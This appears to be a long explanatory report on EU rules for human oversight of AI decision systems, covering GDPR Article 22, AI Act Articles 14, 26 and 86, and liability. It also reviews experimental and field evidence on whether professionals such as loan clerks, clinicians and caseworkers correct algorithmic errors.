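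Product liability won't help this applicant. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial loss. If an insulin pump proposed a dangerous dose and the supervising doctor failed to notice, however, the injured patient could claim from the manufacturer without proving fault, as long as the pump was defective. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as the doctor's, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the directive also provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

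The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have reduced the burden of proof, let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence, and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). The European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among the member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The official notice followed on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

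National tort law therefore still governs claims based on fault, as Baker McKenzie notes. People in the applicant's position have lost less than it seems, because a recital in the proposal excluded damage that followed from a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice. A bank could have argued that the loan officer's confirmation was such an assessment. The easier rules of proof might then have helped people whom a machine refused outright, but not those whose refusal a human had confirmed without reading the file.

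The loan officer does not face a fine under Article 99, which is aimed at providers, deployers and other operators. Her risk comes from employment law, which differs between countries. The bank could warn her, or dismiss her if she repeatedly neglected her work. Recovering money from her is much harder. German labour courts generally do not hold employees liable for slight negligence, and split the loss between employer and employee for moderate negligence. In France, an employer can normally claim only if the employee meant to harm it. She could also argue in her defence that the bank never gave her the support that Article 26(2) requires. If she reports the workload to the authority, EU whistleblower rules protect her.

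### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human, and Elish adds that this can happen without anyone intending it.

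One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. But designers had left out the display, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the filters that started the accident.

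In another case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel whose job was to take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver was facing possible criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug. A nurse who has to check its advice takes the blame for missing the error. The paper also quotes Elish's observation that aviation certification covers the autopilot but not its interaction with the pilot. If the autopilot works as certified, any failure must then be the pilot's.

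The AI Act could produce the same result. In the loan example, the program has passed its conformity assessment, the instructions tell officers to check the payment history, and the bank has a certificate of the officer's training and a document giving her full authority. Each of these helps an organisation show that it did its part. Together they suggest that the officer alone was at fault, because she was competent, trained and authorised but did not override the refusal. The logs record how quickly she confirmed it, but not that she had 119 other files to finish that day.

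Even so, the two EU laws place their duties and fines on organisations, not on her, and under *juris* the bank can't use her mistake as an excuse. The requirement of "necessary support" gives investigators a reason to examine the workload, a kind of cause that early accounts of Three Mile Island neglected. Whether she counts as a moral crumple zone depends on how much control she had in four minutes. If she could have found the mistake in 20 seconds, she deserves some of the blame.

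The danger is greater where other laws hold individuals responsible. A doctor who misses a dangerous dose may face a negligence claim, professional discipline or prosecution, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act prevents that. The AI Act may make such cases easier to bring, because it requires the hospital to confirm in advance that the doctor had the competence and authority to intervene. To defend the case, the doctor needs the staffing records as much as the system's logs.

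Blame can also shift between organisations. A provider that writes long instructions moves some of the work and responsibility of oversight to its customers. This may be fair to a large bank, but a small employer that buys a hiring tool has little influence on the instructions and may not have the staff to follow them.

Overseers' sense of who is responsible doesn't necessarily follow how much control they have either. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), people oversaw a system that left them six, four, two or only one possible intervention. The number of options did not change how responsible they thought the AI and its developer were. The experiment measured the overseers' own judgements, which may differ from those of a court or an employer.

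Sometimes no one can be held responsible when a system fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a ration shop in India that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. When someone was denied food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible. Assigning a named overseer, as Article 26 of the AI Act requires, guards against this, but it also gives others a convenient person to blame.

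### Can penalties keep oversight real?

If breaches are hard to prove, a penalty equal to the damage is too small to deter them. If an organisation pays in only half of all cases, the penalty must be twice the damage. Bauer's model applies this reasoning to the payments that companies promise each other in contracts, not to the fines that regulators impose.

In the model, a firm sells expert work that it produces with AI, such as readings of medical scans, and says that competent people are available to catch errors. The client can't tell from the finished work whether this is true. The firm can make its claim credible by promising a large payment if an error gets through, because a firm without capable reviewers would have to pay too often. Suppose an error costs the client €10,000 and the client can prove half of all errors. The firm must then promise at least €20,000. If the client's checking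 tool runs on the same AI model the firm uses, it will tend to miss the same errors, so the promised payment must be larger.

Courts may refuse to enforce such a promise. English courts strike down a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer assumes that a court will enforce a penalty of up to four times the loss if it accepts maintaining human expertise as a legitimate interest, and only the loss itself if it does not. The figure of four comes from a recent English case on default interest. Bauer's most important assumption is that courts will accept this interest only if the market expects them to enforce penalties large enough to distinguish serious firms from the rest.

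This makes expectations self-fulfilling. In Bauer's calibration, a promise works only if it is worth at least a certain multiple of the loss, which ranges from about 1.5 to 3.2 depending on the type of work and how far the parties share an AI model. If everyone expects courts to enforce only the loss, no promise works, so courts see no human expertise to protect and enforce only the loss. If everyone expects four times the loss, every promise works and courts enforce them. The dividing line for England is about 1.8 times the loss. Markets that start above it move towards the high penalties, and those that start below it move towards simple compensation.

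A shortage of insurance can push a market past that threshold. Some insurers excluded generative AI from their cover in January 2026. If firms can then afford to pay only 1.5 times the loss, most promises stop working and courts have less reason to enforce high penalties. In the basic model, a shortage that lasts one period does no permanent damage, but one that lasts three does, even if cover later returns. Bauer concludes that keeping a modest amount of cover available throughout is worth more than restoring a large amount later.

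A proof checker has confirmed the logical core of the argument, including the result that a market below the line stays there as long as conditions are no better than before the shortage. The numbers are calibrated rather than estimated, and under other assumptions the English line ranges from 1.6 to 2.2. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human expertise as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling against it would remove the high-penalty outcome in that country. Firms can also avoid the rule on penalties by drafting the payment as a price reduction.

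In the model, a firm either builds or abandons human expertise, and there is no individual overseer. A radiology firm that has promised its clients large payments might hire more reviewers, or it might keep the same number and discipline whoever misses an error.

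## Does complying with one law satisfy the other?

No, a lender can satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR and still breach the AI Act, or the reverse. Article 22 covers decisions about individuals and applies depending on how much a human contributed to the decision, while the AI Act's high-risk rules cover systems and apply depending on what the provider intends them for. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as a product safety law with some concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a law that sets out rights directly.

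### One lender, three designs

Suppose that in 2028 a lender offers business loans to self-employed people, such as an electrician who wants to buy a van. It licenses a program that scores applicants on their personal payment records. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat self-employed people as natural persons, so the program is high-risk. It would not be high-risk if it used only business data. The Consumer Credit Directive, which gives a wider right to human intervention, doesn't cover business loans.

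In the automatic design, the program sends out refusals itself, and an employee reviews a case if the applicant asks. These refusals are solely automated, so the lender needs an exception, most likely the one for contracts. If an exception applies and the reviewer can really change the result, the lender complies with Article 22. The AI Act doesn't forbid automatic refusals either, but it requires the lender to monitor the system, and reviews on request are a poor way to do that. If the program refuses 10,000 people a year and 150 ask for a review, the reviewer sees only 1.5% of the refusals, and not a random sample. The program might misread the tax returns of people who recently changed trades, and the reviews wouldn't reveal this if none of those people asked for one. Someone therefore has to monitor the refusals as a whole. But if the lender did this and offered no reviews, it would breach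 Article 22(3).

In the signature design, a clerk must sign each refusal before it goes out. She signs 400 in an eight-hour day, one every 72 seconds without a break, and follows the score in 99% of cases. The lender believes that her signature takes the refusals outside Article 22, so it offers no reviews. It is probably wrong under the regulators' test for meaningful involvement, and if so, every refusal is an unlawful automated decision. The lender could fix this by relying on the contract exception and offering proper reviews, but then the signature would serve no legal purpose. Under the AI Act, the provider may have met its obligations if the program displays the payment history and lets the clerk override the score. The lender probably hasn't met its own, because 72 seconds per file is hard to reconcile with the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

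In the full-file design, a trained clerk reads the score alongside the accounts, the payment history and the electrician's own explanation, and departs from the score in 12% of cases. If she considers each case this way, the decisions are hers and Article 22 doesn't apply to them, so the lender needs no exception and doesn't have to provide a review. (If a credit agency supplied the score, the agency might still have duties under SCHUFA.) The program is still high-risk, so the lender keeps its duties as a deployer. These include monitoring the system, which the lender must do even if the clerk reads each file carefully.

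### What a rate of departure can prove

Neither law specifies how often people must depart from a system's output. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's published text, requires only that they be able to do so.

A rate measures how often a clerk departs from the score, not whether she departs from it in the right cases. Suppose the program recommends 1,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong. One clerk departs from 120 recommendations, correcting 90 errors and approving 30 people she should have refused. Another departs from 120 at random, correcting about 12 errors and making about 108 new ones. Both have a rate of 12%. If only ten of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, a perfect clerk would depart in 1% of cases, the same rate as the clerk in the signature design.

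The average also doesn't show the direction of the changes. If the program recommends 500 approvals and 500 refusals, a clerk could reach 12% by turning 120 approvals into refusals, which would help none of the people the program recommended refusing. Article 22 also applies to each decision separately. If the clerk signed the electrician's refusal without reading it, the lender can't rely on her careful reading of other people's files. The Amsterdam appeal court likewise reached different results for different Uber drivers under the same procedure.

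The rate is still useful as evidence alongside other facts. Agreement in 99% of files is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when the clerk spends 72 seconds on each file than when the clerk spends 15 minutes. An inspector could also pull files with a known error in the payment record and check whether the clerk caught it. If regulators instead made 12% a legal threshold, a lender could meet it by approving every eighth file.

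### Deciding and supervising

The clerks who sign or decide have a different role from someone who watches an automatic process. Baum and Laux (2026) define this difference by cause and effect in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. Human involvement is constitutive if the process can't produce a result without it, and corrective if the process produces results by default but the human can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. On this definition, the clerks in the signature and full-file designs both have a constitutive role, however routine the signature is, because no refusal goes out without them.

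A well-known scale of automation puts a single step between a computer that acts if a human approves and one that gives the human limited time for a veto, but Baum and Laux regard the difference as a change in kind. When the lender's clerk is ill, no refusals go out if they need her signature, but all of them go out if they are sent after 24 hours unless she stops them.

These categories don't settle whether a decision is solely automated. Suppose the clerk has 24 hours to veto a refusal, reads the whole file, and lets the refusal go out because she agrees with it. Her role is corrective, and she did not change the result. Yet she had authority and considered the case, which is what the regulators look for. The clerk with 72 seconds per file has a constitutive role but neither exercised authority nor considered the case properly.

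Baum and Laux also divide corrective involvement by timing. A supervisor may act before a result takes effect, or check results periodically and change how the system handles later cases. People can also set limits in advance, for instance by requiring the program to refer applicants to a clerk if they have traded for less than a year. The reviewer under Article 22(3) doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because she acts after the refusal has taken effect but changes that refusal rather than later ones. One could treat the refusal as provisional until the review is over, since Baum and Laux accept that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. But the refusal may already have had consequences by then, for example if an electrician has lost the van to another buyer.

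Baum and Laux treat human oversight as always corrective. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. This fits most of Article 14, but not the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. That rule makes human confirmation a condition for acting, and the legislators put it in the article on human oversight. The exception doesn't refute Baum and Laux's scheme, because they don't set out to interpret the Act's own terms. But because of it, the lender can't rule out a clerk as an overseer merely because she also makes decisions.

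One person can hold both roles, but they acknowledge that this creates a conflict. The clerk in the full-file design would be supervising a process that includes her own decisions. They suggest having someone independent review the overall patterns, or designing the system to show her where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The lender could ask an analyst outside the lending team to check the figures each month.

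### Can supervision protect people better than a signature?

Baum and Laux argue that well-organised supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than the human decision that the wording of Article 22 seems to require. Whether it does depends largely on the kind of errors the system makes.

Suppose the program recommends 10,000 refusals, of which 500 are wrong. Clerks who spend 72 seconds on each file need 200 hours and depart from the score 100 times. If half of these departures correct a wrong refusal, they help 50 people who deserved a loan. Now suppose a supervisor instead spends 125 hours reading a random sample of 500 refusals, at 15 minutes each. The sample should contain about 25 wrong refusals, and she recognises 20. If half of all the errors come from a single fault, such as misreading one line of a tax form, about ten of her 20 cases will show it. The lender can then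 trace the fault and reverse all 250 refusals it caused, plus the other ten she found, for a total of 260 corrections.

But if the errors have nothing in common, she corrects only 20, and the hasty clerks do better. The claim therefore holds for systematic faults, as long as the lender can find and reverse the earlier results.

The comparison also pairs good supervision with poor decision-making. Clerks who read every file for 15 minutes and recognised 80% of the errors would correct 400, but this would take 2,500 hours. Regulators already reject approvals given without real review, so the argument is a stronger objection to the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR than to how regulators apply it.

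Supervision is also hard to do well. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies of automation", which observes that people who no longer do a task themselves get less practice, just when their remaining role becomes more demanding. They also distinguish people who form a judgement independently from people whose judgement is partly made up of the machine's categories. A supervisor who has for years seen applicants only as "stable" or "volatile", the program's labels, may no longer recognise a mistake in the labels.

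Even in the favourable case, 240 people are left with a wrong refusal. The electrician may be one of them, and supervision alone would give her no hearing, because the supervisor will never open her file unless she can ask for a review. Adding good supervision to the automatic design, which offers reviews on request, could well protect applicants better than the signature design, even though most refusals would go out without a human seeing them.

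### Who can act on a refusal

Under the GDPR, the electrician can enforce her rights herself. In the automatic design, she can demand a human review, complain to the data protection authority or go to court. She has the same rights in the signature design if the signature is only a formality, but the lender will deny this, so she has to prove it first. In the full-file design, she has no right to a review under Article 22, though she can still ask for her data and have errors corrected.

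The AI Act mainly imposes duties on the provider and the lender and leaves enforcement to authorities. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. For a regulated bank, that authority is normally the financial supervisor, so the electrician may have to deal with a different authority under each law. A market surveillance authority can require the provider to correct the program for all its customers, which no individual request under Article 22 of the GDPR can achieve, but the authority doesn't have to reconsider her loan.

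Article 86 contains the AI Act's main individual right. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III (except those for critical infrastructure). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Because the decision doesn't have to be solely automated, the right covers the full-file design, where the electrician can't rely on Article 22, but it doesn't entitle her to a review of the decision.

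The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. In the automatic design, the electrician would first use the GDPR's right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice set out in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. People refused before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 will have trouble relying on Article 86.

Article 86 could be most valuable in the signature design. An honest explanation of the system's role would have to mention that the clerk nearly always follows the score, and perhaps that she has about a minute per file. This would help the electrician argue that the refusal was solely automated and that the lender owes her a review. The Act doesn't specify whether the explanation must be that detailed, and a lender might write only that "a member of staff took the final decision". The lender also can't explain what it doesn't know about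 the system. Punzi and colleagues connect the right to an explanation with the transparency duties on providers, which determine how much a deployer can find out about its own system.

### When a system that assists people is not high-risk

A system used in one of the sensitive areas of Annex III can avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The provider must show that the system does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting uploaded files into payslips and bank statements; improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a clerk's letter; checks finished decisions against earlier patterns, subject to proper human review; or does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating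 a foreign tax return.

A credit score provider can't obtain this exemption by requiring a clerk's signature, because under the Commission's draft, human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is limited in one of these ways. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory. Splitting the program into small modules doesn't work either, because the draft treats modules that together influence a decision as one system. A document sorter can remain exempt if it is genuinely separable from the score.

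In any case, Article 6(3) never exempts a system that profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and the electrician's score meets that definition in all three designs.

Article 22 can also apply where the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. The European Commission notes that some automated decision-making systems are not AI systems, because an AI system has to infer how to produce its output. If the lender's program only applied a fixed rule written by its staff, such as refusing anyone with two missed payments, it would probably fall outside the AI Act, but its refusals would still be solely automated. The Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* also exclude from the high-risk category credit checks on a company owner who backs the company's loan, although the GDPR protects the owner's personal data. The guidelines are not binding,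 and the consultation on them was open until 23 July 2026.

### Joint guidance on the two laws

The Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. They had not published a draft by early December 2026, although in a January opinion the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, still expected the guidelines that year. An EU official said in March that the guidelines would not wait for the pending amendments (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*).

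The guidelines may not cover human oversight in much detail. At a conference in Dublin, EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė named transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability as topics for the guidelines, according to Roccia in *A view from Brussels*. She also indicated that organisations might be able to combine the impact assessments under the two laws in one document. That would save the lender some paperwork, but it would still need to know whether the employee who reviews refusals under Article 22(3) can also be its overseer under Article 26, and whether an overseer's spot check counts as human involvement in the cases checked.

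In October 2025, the Commission and the EDPB endorsed a draft of their first joint guidelines, which cover the Digital Markets Act for large online platforms. The EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026) show that it expected a final version only towards the end of 2026, with translation and formal adoption still to follow. If the AI Act guidelines take as long, even a draft published in early 2027 would not be final before the high-risk duties start to apply that December.

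## Do people correct the machine when they may?

A person who can override a machine will fix some of its errors and also reverse some of its correct results. Overrides make decisions more accurate only if they fix more errors than they introduce.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 30% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 5% of the right ones. She corrects 30 errors but adds 45 (5% of 900), so the total rises from 100 to 115. If the program had got 200 wrong, the same reviewer would have corrected 60 errors and added 40, and the total would have fallen to 180.

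Overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. In the first example only 30 of her 75 overrides are right, and in the second 60 of 100 are. If *e* is the program's error rate, *c* the share of wrong outputs she catches and *r* the share of right outputs she reverses, the condition is *c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*). Her overrides leave the number of errors unchanged when *e* equals *r* / (*c* + *r*), which for her is about 14%.

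The same reviewer does more damage as the program improves:

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| 100 | 30 | 45 | 115 |
| 40 | 12 | 48 | 76 |
| 20 | 6 | 49 | 63 |

When the program is wrong in only 2% of cases, she triples the number of errors. To avoid adding errors overall, she could reverse at most six of the 980 correct results, or about 0.6%. Her catch rate may also fall, because a better program's remaining errors are probably harder to spot. Bauer similarly argues of Article 14 that people's ability to oversee a system declines precisely when the system works well.

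If a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time ignores the program and decides every case afresh, the final error rate is 10%, however accurate the program was. So a reviewer who is less accurate than the program can still improve on its decisions, but only if she can tell when to accept them.

This calculation counts all errors as equally bad, but a wrong refusal can hurt an applicant more than a wrong approval hurts a bank. With 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the reviewer's work is still worthwhile if each error she corrects matters more than one and a half times as much as each error she adds. With 20 errors, each correction would have to matter more than eight times as much.

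The result also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the reviewer sees only the refusals that people contest, and people with a mistake in their file have more reason to contest. If 30% of the contested refusals are wrong, the same reviewer reduces the number of errors in 1,000 cases from 300 to 245. Review on request can therefore help even where checking every decision would do harm. There were also many opportunities for useful overrides among the airline passenger matches, at least five in six of which officers rejected.

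### When the machine is the better judge

The arithmetic suggests that human review should help most when the reviewer is better at the task than the machine, and experiments largely support this. The newest overview, in *AutoAnalysis*, is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), who used AI agents to find and read studies of people working with generative AI. Their October 2026 release combines 1,955 results from 420 papers and expresses each as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of individual scores.

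People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53, a medium-sized effect. But 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, also measured the AI working alone, and in these the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the two alone. The experiments varied widely, and leaving out the most unusual ones shrinks this loss to 0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected errors.

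An earlier meta-analysis is more relevant to oversight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a loan officer does with a credit score. On average, the combination scored 0.23 below the better of the person or the AI alone, and 0.27 below in tasks where people chose between fixed options.

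These averages combine two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Judging human oversight requires comparing the same machine with and without supervision. The 0.54 shortfall is that comparison, so adding a person made the results worse in the cases where the AI alone was better.

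One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis shows the split clearly because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time at both detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. People alone were right about 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This hypothesis fits the arithmetic, since expertise should raise the share of errors caught and lower the share of correct results reversed.

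AI has since improved relative to people. In the 2026 data, AI alone significantly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, the kind most like credit scoring or shortlisting. If overseers of future systems more often judge less accurately than the system, a general power to override will improve accuracy less than it did in the experiments of 2020 to 2023, unless the overseer has information that the system lacks.

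In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on extra knowledge of this kind. They gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information that the AI didn't have, or both. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information. If the same shadow on an X-ray leads a radiologist to suspect pneumonia and the AI to predict it, treating the prediction as independent evidence partly counts the shadow twice.

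### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

Besides accuracy, oversight under Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights. A system can be accurate on average and still disadvantage women or foreigners. To test whether overseers prevent this, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

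The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI used neither characteristic.

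Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with grades from one of the two AIs. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not.

The professionals followed both AIs to the same limited extent. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

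The AI still affected who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this tendency, and the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices in all three groups, and they overrode the fair AI partly to pick the kind of applicant they preferred.

The Joint Research Centre's summaries stress different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Both are accurate, because a weak influence is enough to shift outcomes if it always favours the same group. If an employer chooses between equally good men and women 1,000 times and a biased grade raises the men's chances from 50% to 55%, it hires 550 men and 450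 women, even though its recruiters ignored the grade nearly every time.

Overseers who review one case at a time would also struggle to notice such a shift, since it appears only in the totals. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that people in this experiment showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. If so, the warning about automation bias that Article 14 calls for would have addressed the wrong problem.

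The experiment was artificial because it used an adding task instead of a real job. The professionals also knew nothing about an applicant that the AI didn't know, whereas a real recruiter can read a cover letter or ask a question. This lack of extra information made it hard for them to improve accuracy. The experiment was still a fair test of whether people stop discrimination, since the interface showed them gender and nationality and the researchers had warned them about both.

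### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Medical experiments have a correct answer, so they come closer to measuring what share of wrong outputs people catch and what share of right outputs they reverse. Bauer cites a 2023 crossover experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments. Bauer calls the outcome a case of Article 14(4)(b) "failing in exactly the way the provision anticipates", but the full results are more favourable to the clinicians.

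The clinicians worked at 20 hospitals and ranged from specialists to orthopaedic surgeons without training in sports medicine. Each read the same 200 scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. They made 290 errors with the AI, and Bauer attributes 132 of these (45.5%) to automation bias because the clinician was right without the AI but wrong after seeing its incorrect diagnosis. In another 833 cases, a clinician who was wrong without the AI was right after seeing its correct diagnosis.

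According to the published figures, the AI alone was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and clinicians using it were wrong in 3.6%. They gave the right answer in about two thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong, and a wrong answer in fewer than 1% of those where it was right. By the arithmetic above, these clinicians would have improved any system with an error rate above roughly 1%. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining errors largely because so few errors remained.

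The clinicians had only one condition to look for, the screen displayed how reliable the AI was at each level of output, and the researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes. Despite this help, the AI misled them most often where its displayed confidence was lowest. Clinicians outside sports medicine were more easily swayed than the specialists. The 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards all denied that the AI had misled them, even though they knew it made mistakes.

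Another experiment, reported in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, had much worse results. When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians made the right diagnosis in 23.6% of cases if the AI explained its reading of the particular image, and in 26.1% if it explained how it worked in general. When the advice was right, the figures were 92.8% and 85.3%. By the same arithmetic, these physicians would make fewer errors than the AI alone only if it was wrong more than about 23% of the time with the first kind of explanation, or 36% with the second, and few hospitals would buy a system with such error rates.

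The break-even point was about 1% in one medical experiment and above 20% in another. The tasks, interfaces and physicians all differed, and it is unclear from the results which difference mattered most. These findings rule out a general answer to whether doctors can oversee diagnostic AI, so a hospital has to measure both rates with its own staff and system.

Explanations help less reliably than Article 14's emphasis on understanding and interpretation might suggest. Physicians who were given explanations of the particular image trusted the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that, in a study published in December 2023, deliberately biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, to 61.7%. Adding explanations raised accuracy to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

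The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant effect of explanations. In the 2026 release, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its output. But they measured that gain against people working alone, so the explanations may have helped people accept correct advice rather than detect errors. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

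### Overseers at work

People in experiments know that someone is watching and that nobody will lose a home or a child because of their answer. Field studies avoid this problem, but they rarely have a reliable record of which outputs were wrong.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to test whether people correct a machine's errors. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of neglect or abuse warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records on the family. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. The county later discovered that the program had miscalculated some inputs, in part because database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers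 had seen some scores that were too high or too low.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Those decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so the workers were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

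This is some of the best evidence that professionals can recognise a machine's errors in real work. It is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and because "wrong" meant that a score differed from what the model should have calculated, not that it misjudged the danger to the child. If the model was inaccurate for a type of family, the recalculated score would be inaccurate too, and the comparison would not show whether the workers noticed.

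The usual counterexample comes from Polish unemployment offices, where a computer sorted jobseekers into profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks had the authority to change a profile but rarely did. This shows that a formal power to override can go almost unused for reasons that have little to do with the law, though the rate of changes doesn't establish how many profiles were wrong.

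In more recent field research, professionals in several settings have resisted scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university during its 2021–2022 admissions round. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. On average, applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when the officer saw the more favourable score, even when the models disagreed substantially.

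Arbitrary differences between the models therefore did not decide who got in. But the result would have been the same whether officers corrected the scores or paid them little attention. The experiment couldn't show which happened, because there is no correct answer to whom a university should admit. The university also didn't use the scores as a cut-off, and officers had essays and recommendation letters that the models lacked. Staff at a bank that refuses everyone below a threshold have less opportunity to disregard the score.

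Overriding a score can make decisions more or less fair. Lee and colleagues describe later research on the Allegheny hotline, by Cheng and colleagues, in which workers' judgement reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation to 9%, from 20% under the algorithm alone. They also describe a study by Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges were given a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the disparity. The professionals in both studies used the power that Article 14 is meant to give overseers.

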